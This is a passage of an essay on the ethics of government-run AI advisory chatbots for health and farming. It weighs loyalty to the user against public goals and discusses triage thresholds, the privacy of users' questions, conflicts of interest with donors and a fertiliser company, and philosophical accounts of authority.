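Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 1,000 messages describe a real emergency. A strict setting catches 16 of them and wrongly flags 50 other messages, while a cautious setting catches 19 and wrongly flags 200. If flagged messages go to a human desk, as in PROMPTS, the cautious setting finds three more emergencies but gives the staff 150 extra conversations. If the chatbot instead sends everyone it flags to hospital, 150 more women make an unnecessary journey. At $19 a trip, the figure in the earlier example of the widow, those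 journeys cost $2,850, or $950 for each extra emergency found. A health ministry might think that cheap, but women who weren't seriously ill would be paying it.

The setting should therefore be easy to inspect and change. Noora Health, a non-profit whose programme trains patients' families in hospitals across nine Indian states, first used a language model to classify messages as emergencies or not in one step. Staff could analyse its mistakes only by reading its reasoning one message at a time. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026) describes the replacement, in which the model only identifies the symptoms and written rules determine their urgency. Clinicians have added 48 rules without changing the model's prompt. A ministry or a patients' group could read the rules and object to any of them. The system still needs testing because the model can misread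 a symptom.

An adviser that says only "see a doctor" can also leave people without help. An Indian WhatsApp service for pregnant women used to send scripted information and store the questions its script couldn't answer. *MATRI* (2026) uses 781 of those questions to test a new assistant, which doesn't diagnose but answers routine questions and recognises symptoms that need care the same day or immediately. The assistant gives a woman with a minor worry an answer at home, and it could be extended to tell her when she can safely wait for the nurse's next visit.

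The right amount of caution also depends on who is asking. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes an assistant for government nurse-midwives in Zanzibar, who often work with little specialist support. Telling such a nurse to consult a health professional is useless, because she is the one on duty. The system prompt therefore treats every clinical question as within scope, including questions about emergencies and medicines. An ASHA's role is between a patient's and a nurse's. One ASHA had met families who couldn't afford hospital treatment for a very small baby, and she asked ASHABot about home care so that she would be ready next time. Recommending only a hospital would have been correct but left her no better prepared. A better answer would tell her that the baby needs a hospital, then explain how to keep the baby warm and fed if the family won't or can't go.

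### Private questions and supervisors

ASHAs valued ASHABot partly because they could ask it things they would not ask a supervisor. Some had been scolded for not knowing the basics. One ASHA, at a crowded session, had given two babies each other's vaccines. By her account, ASHABot told her that she could give the missed vaccines the following month, and she stopped worrying. Otherwise, she said, she would have kept going back to their homes to check on the babies.

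A supervisor would have good reason to want to know about this mistake, since she could have checked the babies and made the sessions less chaotic. But the ASHA might never have asked if she had expected her supervisor to read the question, so a supervisor who read everything could learn of fewer mistakes. Airlines deal with a similar problem through confidential reporting schemes, in which pilots describe their errors to a body that doesn't employ them. A health service could similarly have an independent clinician read the questions, follow up any danger to a patient and tell supervisors only which mistakes are common.

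The ASHAs had less privacy than the study's design suggests. Ramjee and colleagues kept the conversations from supervisors, and they say the ASHAs were mistaken to believe that someone was monitoring their questions. Yet they and staff from their non-profit partner, Khushi Baby, read the questions and answers throughout the trial to keep it safe. When ASHABot forwarded a spoken question to the nurse-midwives, it included the original recording, and in a single district a supervisor might well recognise the voice.

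Fear of being watched changed what the ASHAs asked. One typed a question about menstruation and deleted it because she thought a male field worker was replying. Another avoided asking about domestic violence in case a leaked record harmed the woman's family. A few sent as many questions as they could because they thought it would count in their favour. Ramjee and colleagues warn that a government might use such a chatbot to monitor ASHAs' performance and decide their incentive payments. That would discourage honest questions and encourage pointless ones, though usage might still rise.

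### Telling the state something private

Patients also worry about who reads their questions. For *Designing Around Stigma*, Shahnawaz, Shafique and colleagues (2026) built a menstrual health chatbot with students at government women's colleges in Lahore, Pakistan. Thirty took part in group workshops, and 13 students then used the chatbot for two weeks, exchanging 403 messages with it. Students talked mainly about menstruation in the groups, but alone with the chatbot they also asked about pregnancy, fertility, urinary infections and menopause. One told a researcher that her questions would depend on whether a man or a woman would read them.

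The chatbot helped some users question what they had heard at home. One student took medicine for period pain for the first time after it told her this was safe. It handled local ideas less well. When a user asked whether her dental medicine was "warm", she meant a traditional quality that people believe makes bleeding worse, but the chatbot interpreted this as temperature. The study was small and its users were educated, so we can't tell from it how a national service would perform.

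A university ran this chatbot, and a state version might have provided less information. Pakistan's national curriculum leaves out sexual and reproductive health, so a knowledge base limited to official teaching material would have had little on most of these questions. The researchers used answers from a gynaecologist instead.

Privacy can also fail within the household. Six of the 13 students shared a phone with their mother or sister, and one of them deleted each message as soon as she read it. In Kenya, a small share of women enrolled in PROMPTS on a partner's or neighbour's phone. A woman's partner could then read a reply about contraception or his violence before she did. A service could reduce the danger by asking at enrolment who else reads the messages, and by leaving sensitive words out of unprompted messages.

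Giving information to the state can also help patients. PROMPTS asks women about the care they received and passes the combined results to clinics and health managers, who can use them to find poor care. But if only three women gave birth at a clinic that month, its staff may guess who complained. Logs of refused questions are riskier. ASHABot rejects questions about the sex of a fetus, so a log of its refusals would identify health workers who had asked about something illegal. If the police or an employer could see the log, some workers would stop asking about anything close to the subject.

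Complete secrecy would be dangerous too. The woman who hears voices telling her to harm her baby needs the service to alert a clinician, even if she hasn't asked for one. Her message should go to the people who can treat her and not to those who might punish her. That is hard to guarantee when the same government runs the clinic, the police and the benefits office.

Technical measures help only partly. CataractBot removes names and other identifying details before a question goes to the language model, which hides patients' identities from the model company but not from the hospital. The assistant in *MAM-AI* runs on the nurse's own device, so her questions need not go to a government server. If they don't, no clinician would see a dangerous question or a wrong answer unless the nurse reported it.

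## The case for loyalty to the user

A woman who tells a health service that voices are urging her to harm her baby probably assumes that whoever reads the message will try to help her. If an official used it to cut off her benefits, she could fairly feel betrayed, even though nobody had promised her anything. The argument for loyalty extends this thought to a farmer who asks about caterpillars. It has four steps:

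1. To offer something as advice is to invite a person to rely on it for her own ends.
2. The user of a state adviser usually can't check the advice, and may have no other adviser.
3. Anyone who invites such reliance from a person in that position owes her loyalty, or must at least disclose any other aims.
4. So the adviser should put the user's interests first.

The third step would still let a ministry announce that it wants farmers to use less pesticide and then keep giving the same answers. The conclusion follows only if disclosing such aims isn't enough for the people who use these services. The argument also doesn't settle whether the adviser should serve the user's informed preferences, her wellbeing or something else.

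### Advice, orders and public information

In *Leviathan* (1651), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes distinguished command from counsel. Someone who commands gives his own will as the reason to obey, while someone who counsels gives reasons based on the benefit to the listener. Both can take the same grammatical form. "Water your seedlings after you plant them" is phrased as an order, but from an extension officer it is advice, because it is meant to help the farmer's crop and she can ignore it without penalty.

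In *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, the philosopher Edward Hinchman describes telling somebody something as inviting them to trust the speaker, and a companion paper applies the idea to advice. On this view, a farmer advised to spray for armyworm tonight has to judge whether the adviser knows the pest's biology and is trying to help her, but she doesn't have to work out the biology herself.

| | Example | Why the listener should act on it | What the speaker owes her |
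|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Wait 14 days after spraying before you sell the crop | The law requires it | Legal authority and a clear rule |
| Public information | The rains should reach this district around 10 June | She decides for herself what to do about it | Accuracy |
| Advice | Treat your maize tonight | It should serve her own aims | Accuracy, and a fair account of her options |

Advice answers the question "What should I do?", so an adviser who omits the treatment that would suit the farmer best has answered badly, even if every sentence is true. Orders and forecasts don't have to meet this standard. An order can openly serve other people. For example, a required waiting period before harvest protects whoever eats the crop, and an inspector can enforce it without claiming that it makes the farmer richer. A forecast can leave out what to plant because it doesn't claim to tell farmers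 what to do.

### Does a government service invite this reliance?

Some government services give hardly any advice. Kisan e-Mitra tells a farmer why a payment is late, and the monsoon messages of 2025 told people when to expect rain. Bharat-VISTAAR, which the state broadcaster introduced as a "digital companion" for farmers, goes further by answering questions about their crops and pests.

People may know that governments have policies, as they do when they see an anti-smoking poster, but an advisory AI also asks about their symptoms and tells them what to do. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that the developer of an AI assistant can commit itself to users through the assistant's design. If the assistant presents itself as attentive to a user's interests and encourages her to rely on it, the developer has undertaken to act for her, even if it denies this in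 the terms of service. Lange thinks the undertaking is stronger when the assistant is used for sensitive advice, invites users to disclose a lot, or is meant for long-term use.

PROMPTS, which answers a pregnant woman's questions for months, meets all three conditions. FarmerChat meets only some of them when a farmer uses it once to identify a beetle. Lange has in mind commercial assistants that people use over weeks or months, but duration seems a poor guide in an emergency. A woman who is bleeding may rely completely on a single answer, just as a patient relies on a doctor she will never meet again.

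The first step of the argument therefore holds for personal recommendations but not for payment dates. One service can provide both, so it makes more sense to apply the duty to each answer than to the whole app.

### What a fiduciary owes

A fiduciary is someone with a legal duty to act for another person's benefit, such as a trustee or a lawyer. Some people become fiduciaries by taking on a recognised role, and others because of how a relationship actually works. Lange puts the developers of AI assistants in the second group. The duty arises when one party undertakes to act for another, who reasonably relies on it. Power over someone isn't enough to create the duty. An employer, for example, controls a worker's livelihood but doesn't have to run the firm for her benefit.

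Lange lists four duties, which translate fairly easily to a state adviser:

- *Loyalty.* Don't subordinate the user's interests to your own or to anyone else's. A health ministry would break this duty if it hid the side effects of a contraceptive to meet a target.
- *Care.* Find out what a competent adviser would know, including harms that show up only across many users. A ministry that could check whether its advice loses farmers money, and doesn't, fails in this duty even if the advice is good.
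- *Good faith.* Change the service only for purposes that fit the reasons people use it.
- *Candour.* Tell users what they need to know to protect themselves. If a department removes every insecticide from a library that farmers have used for a year, it should tell them.

A fiduciary can be disloyal without doing any harm. Lange's example is a trustee who invests trust money in a venture from which she personally profits. She has broken her duty even if the venture succeeds, because the beneficiary was entitled to a judgement free of that conflict. By this standard, any complaint Vemula Padmavathi had against a restricted library would not depend on whether the traps caught her leaf borers.

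That is a demanding rule for governments, which always have some stake in the harvest. Lange's remedies make it more workable. An adviser should eliminate a conflict where possible. Otherwise, it should keep the conflict from affecting the advice or, if that fails, stop the conflicted activity. Andhra Pradesh could keep its natural farming target but have agronomists outside the programme choose the pest documents. A health ministry that pays frontline workers for each sterilisation could pay them for the visit instead.

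Several bodies may owe these duties at once, because Lange assigns each duty to whoever controls the relevant decision. If a department chooses the documents and a non-profit writes the system prompt, each answers for its own part. The non-profit can't excuse a misleading prompt by pointing out that the ministry asked for it.

Farmers would find it hard to enforce any of this in court as a fiduciary duty. In 2011 the Supreme Court of Canada threw out such a claim by nursing-home residents in Alberta, who said the province had let homes overcharge them. The court reasoned that a government must act for the whole public, so it will rarely owe loyalty to one group. Lange's proposals concern how developers organise themselves, not individual lawsuits. He also acknowledges an objection from the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen that labelling all digital platforms as fiduciaries could crowd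 out stronger regulation. A ministry could likewise fend off an independent audit by calling its chatbot loyal.

### When disclosure is enough

Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*, call an AI system loyal to the degree that its designers minimise conflicts of interest, make the remaining ones transparent, and have it put users' interests first. They don't think transparency is enough, because companies either bury disclosures in terms that nobody reads or show them so often that people dismiss them, as they do with privacy pop-ups.

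Disclosure is even harder on a voice line for farmers than with assistants such as Siri and Alexa, because a farmer who calls has to sit through any warning before she hears about her tomatoes. By the fifth call she will probably have stopped listening to the warning.

Disclosure works better when the listener can act on it. A doctor who assesses disability claims can tell a claimant that she is working for the benefits office. The claimant can then be careful about what he says and see his own doctor about his back pain. A farmer who hears that a service recommends only natural methods can ask someone else about insecticides, but the only other person to ask may be a shopkeeper who sells them. A pregnant woman two hours from a clinic may have nobody else to ask.

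The notice is also more useful if it names what the service leaves out and whom the farmer can ask about it. She can act on "Chemical treatments also exist for this pest, but this service doesn't cover them, so ask your extension officer whether one is worth the cost", but not on "This service supports government policy". If she can reach an officer, the more specific notice gives her much of what a loyal service would.

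So how much an adviser owes a user depends on whether she has a good alternative. If she does, a specific disclosure may be enough, but otherwise she needs an adviser that takes her side. Some users try the advice on a corner of their land or check it on Google, but neither method reliably reveals a treatment that the adviser never mentioned. A chatbot also usually can't tell which users have someone else to ask, so it is safer to design it as if none of them do.

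### Doctors with two masters

One objection to demanding undivided loyalty from a chatbot is that society doesn't demand it from public doctors. They work for both their patients and the state, so they keep to budgets, report infectious diseases and try to meet vaccination targets.

Doctors call the problem dual loyalty, and its best-known case is the death of the anti-apartheid activist Steve Biko. Police in South Africa beat Biko in September 1977. Benjamin Tucker, a doctor employed by the state, examined him and thought he should go to hospital, but gave way when the police objected. They drove Biko more than 1,000 kilometres to Pretoria in the back of a Land Rover, and he died there. The medical council struck Tucker off in 1985. Tucker later said he had come to identify too closely with the state, especially the police.

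In the early 2000s, Physicians for Human Rights and the University of Cape Town drew on such cases in their guidelines, *Dual Loyalty and Human Rights in Health Professional Practice*. The guidelines make loyalty to the patient the norm, but allow for cases where doctors have to put another interest first, for instance to protect other people from serious harm. Reporting a case of cholera is such an exception. The report follows a public rule and has a narrow purpose, and the doctor still treats the patient as well as she can.

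A budget can limit what a clinic provides without limiting what its doctors may say. A 2015 British case illustrates this. Nadine Montgomery, a diabetic woman, gave birth in a public hospital in Scotland. Her obstetrician had not told her about the 9% to 10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck, because she thought that women who knew would ask for a caesarean. The shoulders did get stuck, and the baby was left with severe disabilities. The UK Supreme Court ruled that doctors must tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. The obstetrician had left out an option because the patient might choose it. Removing insecticides from a chatbot's library also withholds an option that the user might choose.

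Doctors also have some protection that software lacks, because they have a professional body behind them and can work outside the ministry. Tucker could have refused, as other doctors have. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that an AI system could be more loyal than a doctor, since it presumably has no salary or pride to protect. But when an operator changes a chatbot's documents, the chatbot will normally answer from the new ones, so the protection has to come from rules about who may change the documents and why.

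### When loyal advice to each farmer hurts them all

Loyalty to one user can harm other people. Aguirre and colleagues discuss an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a user has double-booked his anniversary dinner with a visit from the UN secretary-general, so his assistant delays the secretary-general's plane. They argue that a loyal system should weigh other people's interests as its user would, but must give those interests at least a minimum weight and stay within some hard ethical limits. Human professionals accept limits on loyalty too. For example, a lawyer may not forge evidence for a client.

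That deals with users who want something harmful, but it doesn't help when many users each ask for something innocent. (The next section covers harm to neighbours, such as pesticide in a shared well, as a reason for state policy.) Suppose 100 farmers in an isolated district ask the same adviser whether to grow millet or onions. Millet earns 30,000 shillings a farm. Onions earn each grower 60,000 shillings minus 400 for every farmer who grows them, because the price falls as supply rises.

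| Farmers growing onions | Each onion grower earns | Each millet grower earns | Total for the district |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 30,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 20 | 52,000 | 30,000 | 3,440,000 |
| 40 | 44,000 | 30,000 | 3,560,000 |
| 75 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 100 | 20,000 | – | 2,000,000 |

If 20 farmers grew onions last year, an adviser that looks only at last year's prices will recommend onions to everybody, and they will all switch and earn 20,000 each. This is bad advice, and a loyal adviser would have to predict the effect of its own recommendations. If it does, and recommends onions as long as they pay more than millet, it will stop at about 75 growers. At that point, nobody earns more than they would if the whole district grew only millet.

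The farmers' total income is highest at around 40 onion growers. To keep the number there, the adviser would have to steer the other 60 towards millet, although any one of them could earn more by switching to onions. Loyalty to each user gives it no basis for choosing which 60. An extension officer with a few dozen clients seldom faces this problem, and a lawyer can refuse to act for both sides of a dispute, but a national chatbot advises all the competitors at once. Lange leaves conflicts between users for later work.

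The adviser could tell every farmer how many others plan to grow onions and let them decide. This would be honest and much better than advising them all to grow onions, but the number of growers would still drift towards 75. A lottery or yearly rotation would work better, but the farmers would have to agree to it. This limits loyalty to the user, but only narrowly, because telling one mother how to recognise dehydration does not disadvantage another.

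### Who sets the terms of a free service

A government that pays for a free adviser may seem entitled to decide what the adviser recommends, since nobody has to use it. By the same reasoning, a charity that gives away rice doesn't have to give away beans.

The payer may decide which subjects the service covers, but that doesn't entitle it to slant the advice on them. The state pays public defenders to represent people it is prosecuting, and they owe their loyalty to the defendant. The American Bar Association's model rules let a third party pay a client's lawyer only if the client consents and the payer doesn't interfere with the lawyer's judgement. A government service also isn't exactly a gift, since farmers pay taxes on fuel and other goods.

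The payment method also affects the advice. Aguirre and colleagues recommend tying a provider's revenue to people's use of the assistant rather than to what it does for them. That removes the reward for pushing a product, but a ministry that paid for every message would reward confusing answers, which lead to more questions. A fixed fee avoids both problems.

Lange distinguishes between the measures developers use to improve their systems. Measures of real benefit create no conflict of interest. Satisfaction scores are an imperfect substitute, and relying on them is at first a question of competence. A conflict arises when developers pursue engagement because it brings in money. An adoption target tied to a grant works in much the same way, because it gives the developer a reason to make the recommended practices sound better than they are.

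The objection still has some force, because a ministry might refuse to fund a service that tells farmers its favourite programme doesn't suit them, leaving those farmers with only the pesticide shop for advice. An honest compromise is to offer a narrower service and name it accordingly. If a service recommended only natural methods, farmers would rely on it much less for general advice if it were called a "natural farming helpline" than if it were called a "farmer's companion". The helpline should still tell farmers when natural methods are unlikely to save the crop.

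### Fair treatment of everyone's claims

In a chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel and Keeling write that assistants should be "loyal but not too loyal" to the user. They consider a system misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of four parties (the AI system, its user, its developer or society) at another's expense. A system could do this by favouring the user over society, or by favouring society over the user, for instance by unduly limiting her freedom for a collective goal.

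Counting states among developers complicates the case of a government adviser. A commissioning state has its own aims, and it also claims to speak for society. When a department leaves insecticides out of the adviser's library, it can say it is protecting rivers and soil, which matter to everyone. But it may also want to report more natural farmers before the next budget. One way to separate the two motives is to ask whether the department would still want the restriction if it got no credit for the result.

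Much depends on what counts as disproportionate. Gabriel and Keeling would settle this with principles that come out of fair public deliberation. Their paper *A Matter of Principle?* (2025) criticises two common goals for AI, following human intentions and being helpful, honest and harmless. It argues that neither gives enough guidance when several parties are involved, and that neither takes seriously the need to justify a system's behaviour to the people it affects. Loyalty faces a similar objection, because a neighbour could ask why the adviser treats his interests only as a limit on what it does for somebody else.

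The two views differ on restrictions that the public has approved. A fair debate in Andhra Pradesh, with small farmers well represented, might end in support for a chatbot that mentions only natural methods. Gabriel and Keeling could accept this if the burden on individual farmers was not too great. A strict defender of loyalty would still object that a farmer with a failing crop had relied on the chatbot to tell her what might save it. Fairness handles the onion example better, because a fair process can produce a lottery or a rotation and loyalty can't.

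Contractualism, which looks for principles that people could agree on through a fair process, may support loyalty to the user more often than it seems to. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) takes this approach and points out that it may give different kinds of AI system different principles. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* considers a demanding version, in which nobody affected could reasonably reject the standards. People who didn't know whether they would end up as patients or health ministers would probably choose loyal health advisers, since patients who fear disloyalty hide their symptoms. They might choose strict impartiality for a system that allocates subsidies.

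If so, fairness requires an adviser to be loyal to the user in most cases, and loyalty doesn't need to be the foundation of ethics. But in practice, a fair process takes time and money, and a ministry could hold one workshop with officials and landowners and claim to have consulted the public. Until a credible process has taken place, loyalty is the better default, because the user is usually the party least able to notice or resist unfair treatment.

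### Dealers, donors and a fertiliser company

A farmer who gets advice from a pesticide dealer can tell roughly what his interests are, because she can see that he sells pesticide. A case study from BEAM Exchange, which covers programmes that try to improve markets for the poor, found that Kenyan sellers of seed and other inputs tended to put quick, high-margin sales ahead of lasting relationships with customers.

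Self-interested advice can still be good. Dar and colleagues (2024), in *Private Input Suppliers as Information Agents for Technology Adoption in Agriculture*, tested this in India with a new rice seed that survives floods. Telling dealers about the seed raised adoption by over 50% compared with the usual government approach of informing selected farmers. The dealers stood to gain from stocking a seed that worked, but they would have less reason to tell a customer that her caterpillars weren't worth spraying.

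Donors don't usually profit from the advice, but a loyal adviser still can't serve a third party's goals at the user's expense, however generous those goals are. The Rockefeller Foundation may be right that farmers should use fewer synthetic pesticides. A practical test of loyalty is whether an adviser it funds can tell a particular farmer that the foundation's preferred method would cost her too much. The same test applies to ministries and companies.

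A Kenyan trial is a more complicated case. J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* describes a WhatsApp chatbot that will advise farmers on which fertiliser to use and how much, and on seed, weather and pests. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, is working with the Cereal Growers Association and OCP Kenya, an affiliate of the Moroccan fertiliser company OCP. According to Morocco World News, the Moroccan state owns 95% of OCP, the world's largest phosphate exporter. Kasraoui (2020) reports in *OCP, Keyna's KNTC Team Up to Improve Farmers' Access to Fertilizers* that OCP has also worked with a Kenyan state corporation to supply farmers with affordable fertiliser.

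The farmers in the trial deal with "agripreneurs", local people who deliver inputs, give advice and help farmers reach buyers. The chatbot will send notifications and activity summaries, based on how people use it, to help farmers and agripreneurs coordinate. A farmer who asks about yellow leaves might get a visit from an agripreneur delivering fertiliser. That could solve a problem, since many farmers can't find what an adviser recommends, but it could also turn her question into a sales lead.

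| | Input dealer | Kenyan trial |
|---|---|---|
| Who may gain if she buys more | The dealer | The agripreneur, and OCP if the product is its own |
| What she can see of the conflict | The products on the shelf | Only what the chatbot or the agripreneur tells her |
| What holds bias in check | Rival shops and the hope of repeat business | Independent researchers and a comparison group |
| How far a bias spreads | One shop's customers | Everyone who uses the chatbot |

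The research funding also has a commercial link. It comes from a lab that J-PAL runs with a Moroccan university, and Community Jameel's *J-PAL and UM6P launch new agriculture research lab in Africa* reports that an initial grant from the OCP Foundation helped start it. J-PAL describes the lab as "embedded within" OCP Nutricrops, part of OCP's fertiliser business. The lab's research agenda, J-PAL's *Leveraging Private Sector Innovation to Generate Global Evidence on Farmers' Productivity, Profitability* (2026), favours studies that also serve the company's priorities, including fertiliser and input delivery.

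None of this shows that the chatbot's advice will be biased. Farmers in sub-Saharan Africa use about 18 kilos of fertiliser per hectare, compared with a world average of 134, so many of them could gain by using more. And according to the agenda itself, higher yields don't always bring higher profits. In a Mexican trial it cites, tailored fertiliser advice and a subsidy raised yields by up to 17% but increased incomes only modestly.

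The risk lies in which fertiliser the chatbot recommends. OCP Nutricrops assumes that a balanced mix of nutrients, suited to the site, works better than a uniform or nitrogen-heavy application. This is plausible, and the lab invites researchers to test it, including its effect on profits. Advice based on it would also tend to help a company that sells phosphate. Yet in Duflo and colleagues' Kenyan trials, half a teaspoon of nitrogen fertiliser was profitable, while the official package, which included phosphate, lost money. Soils and prices differ, and the phosphate may not have caused the loss, but a chatbot loyal to the farmer would have to be free to recommend the half teaspoon of nitrogen fertiliser.

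Protecting that freedom should be easier with this chatbot than with the commercial assistants that worry Lange, where a developer's interest in engagement influences the training. Most of the chatbot's fertiliser advice can come from documents and instructions that outsiders can read. Agronomists with no tie to OCP could approve these, and the chatbot could name the nutrients a field needs before it names a brand. The operator could also ask farmers for permission before telling an agripreneur about their questions.

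The pilot, which J-PAL scheduled for February 2026 to January 2027, compares business as usual with a chatbot that advises and coordinates. If fertiliser sales rise, it won't be clear whether better advice or more visits caused the increase. The full trial will add a group that gets only the advice, which should help separate the two effects. OCP Kenya and the growers' association are partners in the measurement as well as the deployment, so it would be worth having somebody else record what farmers spent and earned, and how often the chatbot told them to buy nothing.

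## The case for letting public goals shape the advice

A fertiliser company profits when farmers buy more phosphate, whether or not they need it. A ministry that wants less pesticide in the rivers has no such stake in the sale, and its aim may matter more than one farmer's slightly bigger chilli harvest. It could defend putting that aim ahead of loyalty to the user by arguing that the farmer's choice would harm other people, that the policy is better for her, or that voters gave the government the right to set policy. These arguments justify different things, and a ministry that treats them as one argument can make a weak case look strong.

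### Wells that share the same water

The argument from harm is that people aren't entitled to advice that enriches them by harming their neighbours. If one person's choice harms her neighbours more than it benefits her, an adviser that serves all of them should take that harm into account.

Suppose 50 farmers draw on the same groundwater. Each earns 60,000 rupees a year, and could earn 10,000 more by pumping enough to irrigate a second crop. But each farmer who does this lowers the water table, which raises pumping costs by 400 rupees for each of the 50 farmers, including herself.

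| Neighbours who pump extra | She earns if she holds back | She earns if she pumps extra |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60,000 | 69,600 |
| 25 | 50,000 | 59,600 |
| 49 | 40,400 | 50,000 |

Whatever her neighbours do, she is 9,600 rupees better off if she pumps extra. But if all 50 farmers do so, each earns 50,000 rupees instead of 60,000. They all gain if they all hold back, unlike in the earlier onion example, where the adviser had to choose which farmers would miss out. A ministry can therefore fairly say that restraint is in the farmers' common interest.

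Advice only affects the people who take it. Suppose ten of the 50 use the state's adviser, and it persuades them to hold back. They earn 44,000 rupees each, while the other 40 earn 54,000 each. Compared with a free-for-all, each of the ten loses 6,000 and each of their neighbours gains 4,000. Farmers who hold back earn more than they would in a free-for-all only if at least 26 of the 50 do it. A quota or a higher electricity price would spread the burden more fairly, because it would also apply to farmers who never use the adviser.

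Philosophers also have to explain why anyone should obey a law when one person's obedience makes no noticeable difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), Christopher Wellman answers that, in fairness, anyone who benefits from other people's restraint under a reasonably just scheme owes her own share of it. So if the farmer's neighbours are keeping to a quota, she should too, and the adviser shouldn't help her cheat. This argument doesn't apply if nobody else is holding back, because then she isn't taking advantage of anyone.

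Robert Nozick objected that people can't put you in their debt just by giving you something you never asked for, such as entertainment over a neighbourhood loudspeaker. Defenders of the principle reply that it covers only goods that people can't live decently without, which include drinking water but probably not a ministry's export target.

Even a binding rule can move the harm elsewhere. In 2009 the Indian state of Punjab banned farmers from transplanting rice before 10 June, so that they would pump less water in the hottest weeks. Farmers harvested later and had less time to clear the straw before sowing wheat, so many burned it. Researchers have linked the delay to worse smoke over northern India in November.

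### Spray, antibiotics and vaccines

Pesticide drift is a simpler case than groundwater because one farmer causes the harm and another suffers it. An adviser should tell the farmer who sprays not to do so in wind or near a well, and refuse to help if she intends to anyway. These limits concern how she sprays, so they don't require the adviser to hide from her that a spray exists.

With antibiotics, the public's interest and the patient's often coincide. Patients with colds gain nothing from an antibiotic, so discouraging them from taking one does them no harm. The two interests can conflict when an older child has a mild ear infection, which usually clears up by itself in a few days. An antibiotic might shorten the pain slightly, but each course also helps resistant bacteria to spread. A health ministry can reasonably have its adviser recommend painkillers and a couple of days' wait, provided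 that the adviser explains why and tells the parent which signs mean the child needs to see someone sooner. If the child has pneumonia, the ministry should give resistance no weight, because the child could die.

Vaccines usually protect both the child and everyone else, but the child's interests and the public's can differ once a disease becomes rare. The oral polio vaccine causes paralysis in about one in 2.7 million children who take a first dose. Where polio has disappeared, a parent might work out that her child is safest if other children take the vaccine and hers doesn't. If enough parents refused it for this reason, polio could return. The state therefore has a good reason to recommend the vaccine firmly and to keep recommending it when a parent hesitates. The risk is small enough to state truthfully, so the state has no good reason to deny it.

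### For the user's own good

A ministry may also steer people for their own sake. The argument is that people sometimes choose badly by their own standards, through ignorance, habit or short-sightedness, and that officials who know better should help them choose well.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use its power over a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. But he thought a stranger could pull a man back from an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the man wants to cross the river and doesn't want to fall into it. Once the man knows the danger, Mill thought, the decision is usually his. Much health advice resembles the bridge case. The labourer, for example, wants to get better but is mistaken about what antibiotics do.

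How far a state may go depends on the method. Take a farmer who asks how to deal with caterpillars.

| Method | What the adviser does | What the farmer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Describes traps, neem and an insecticide, with the costs and risks of each | Compare them and choose |
| Nudge | Describes the traps first and offers to explain how to make one | Read on, or ask about the rest |
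| Withhold | Describes only the traps | Choose something else if she hears of it elsewhere |
| Deceive | Tells her that no insecticide kills this caterpillar | Choose on the basis of a false belief |

Nudging is hard to object to in principle, because an adviser has to put something first. The free fertiliser delivery that Duflo and colleagues offered Kenyan farmers just after harvest was a nudge, because the farmers could refuse it without losing anything. But whether something is only a nudge depends partly on the technology. On a phone line, a farmer may hang up after the first suggestion or lose her connection, so she may never hear an option that comes third in a long answer.

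An adviser can be right to withhold information for a short time. If a woman is bleeding and needs to get to hospital now, it should tell her to go and leave the comparison of treatments for later. Withholding can also be right when the information itself is dangerous, as when someone who sounds suicidal asks which pesticide is deadliest. Neither reason applies to a farmer who has caterpillars in her crop and an afternoon to decide what to do. She can compare an insecticide with a trap, and if a ministry thinks she would choose the wrong one, it can tell her why.

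Deception also removes the user's chance to correct the official's mistake, and it can damage services that had no part in it. In 2011 the CIA used a sham hepatitis B vaccination drive in the Pakistani town of Abbottabad to look for Osama bin Laden's family. When the story came out, parents learned that a vaccinator might be working for somebody else. The economists Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann found that childhood vaccination then fell most in districts with strong support for Islamist parties.

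### Elections and Raz's test

The democratic argument is that someone has to decide what an adviser recommends, and an elected government is at least answerable to the people who will use the service. If the government doesn't decide, a software company, a donor or a non-profit will, and farmers can't vote any of them out. This argument doesn't rely on officials being wise.

This is a strong argument for letting the government decide what the service covers, how much to spend on it and which programmes it tells people about. It is a weaker reason to believe the advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes practical authorities, whose directives are reasons to act, from theoretical authorities, such as a doctor making a diagnosis, whose judgements are reasons to believe. Winning an election can give a government the practical authority to ban the spraying of chillies, but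 it doesn't affect whether traps work.

A state can still claim that people do better by following it. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz argues that subjecting one person's will to another's is justified only if the authority serves the people under it. An authority is normally legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by working things out for themselves. The directives should rest on those same reasons, and a person who accepts the directives stops reconsidering the matter each time.

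The test applies separately to each person and each subject. For a farmer, a ministry might pass it on which pesticides cause poisoning, because it has laboratories and she doesn't, but fail it on how much fertiliser to buy. The reasons that count for her include what she owes other people, so a fair water quota can pass even if she would earn more by ignoring it. Raz thinks coordinating people is one of the main things that make governments legitimate.

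Raz adds that authority doesn't extend to choices that are more important to make for yourself than to make well. Government psychologists might pick better friends for you than you would, but you should still pick your own. This condition matters a great deal in health. How many children to have is one such choice, so a health ministry couldn't claim authority over it even if its demographers were right about everything.

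Stephen Darwall objects that passing the test isn't enough. A client might make more money by doing what her financial adviser suggests, but she doesn't owe him obedience, and he can't hold her to account for ignoring him. The same is true of a farmer and a chatbot. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that Raz's account can't explain where democratic authority comes from, since good directives could come from anyone. So the test doesn't replace elections, but it does require a state to prove that its judgement is better than people's own, on this subject and for people like them, before it asks them to defer to it. Several large state programmes have made that claim.

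### Rwanda's approved crops

Rwanda's Crop Intensification Program set out to replace mixed farming with a few marketable crops. Officials choose what each area should grow from six approved food crops, or assign it a cash crop such as tea. Local officials have targets to meet, and farmers who don't comply risk being fined or losing their land. By official measures, the program worked. The share of households using approved seed rose from 3% to 40% between 2007 and 2011, harvests grew, and income poverty fell from 57% in 2006 to 45% in 2011.

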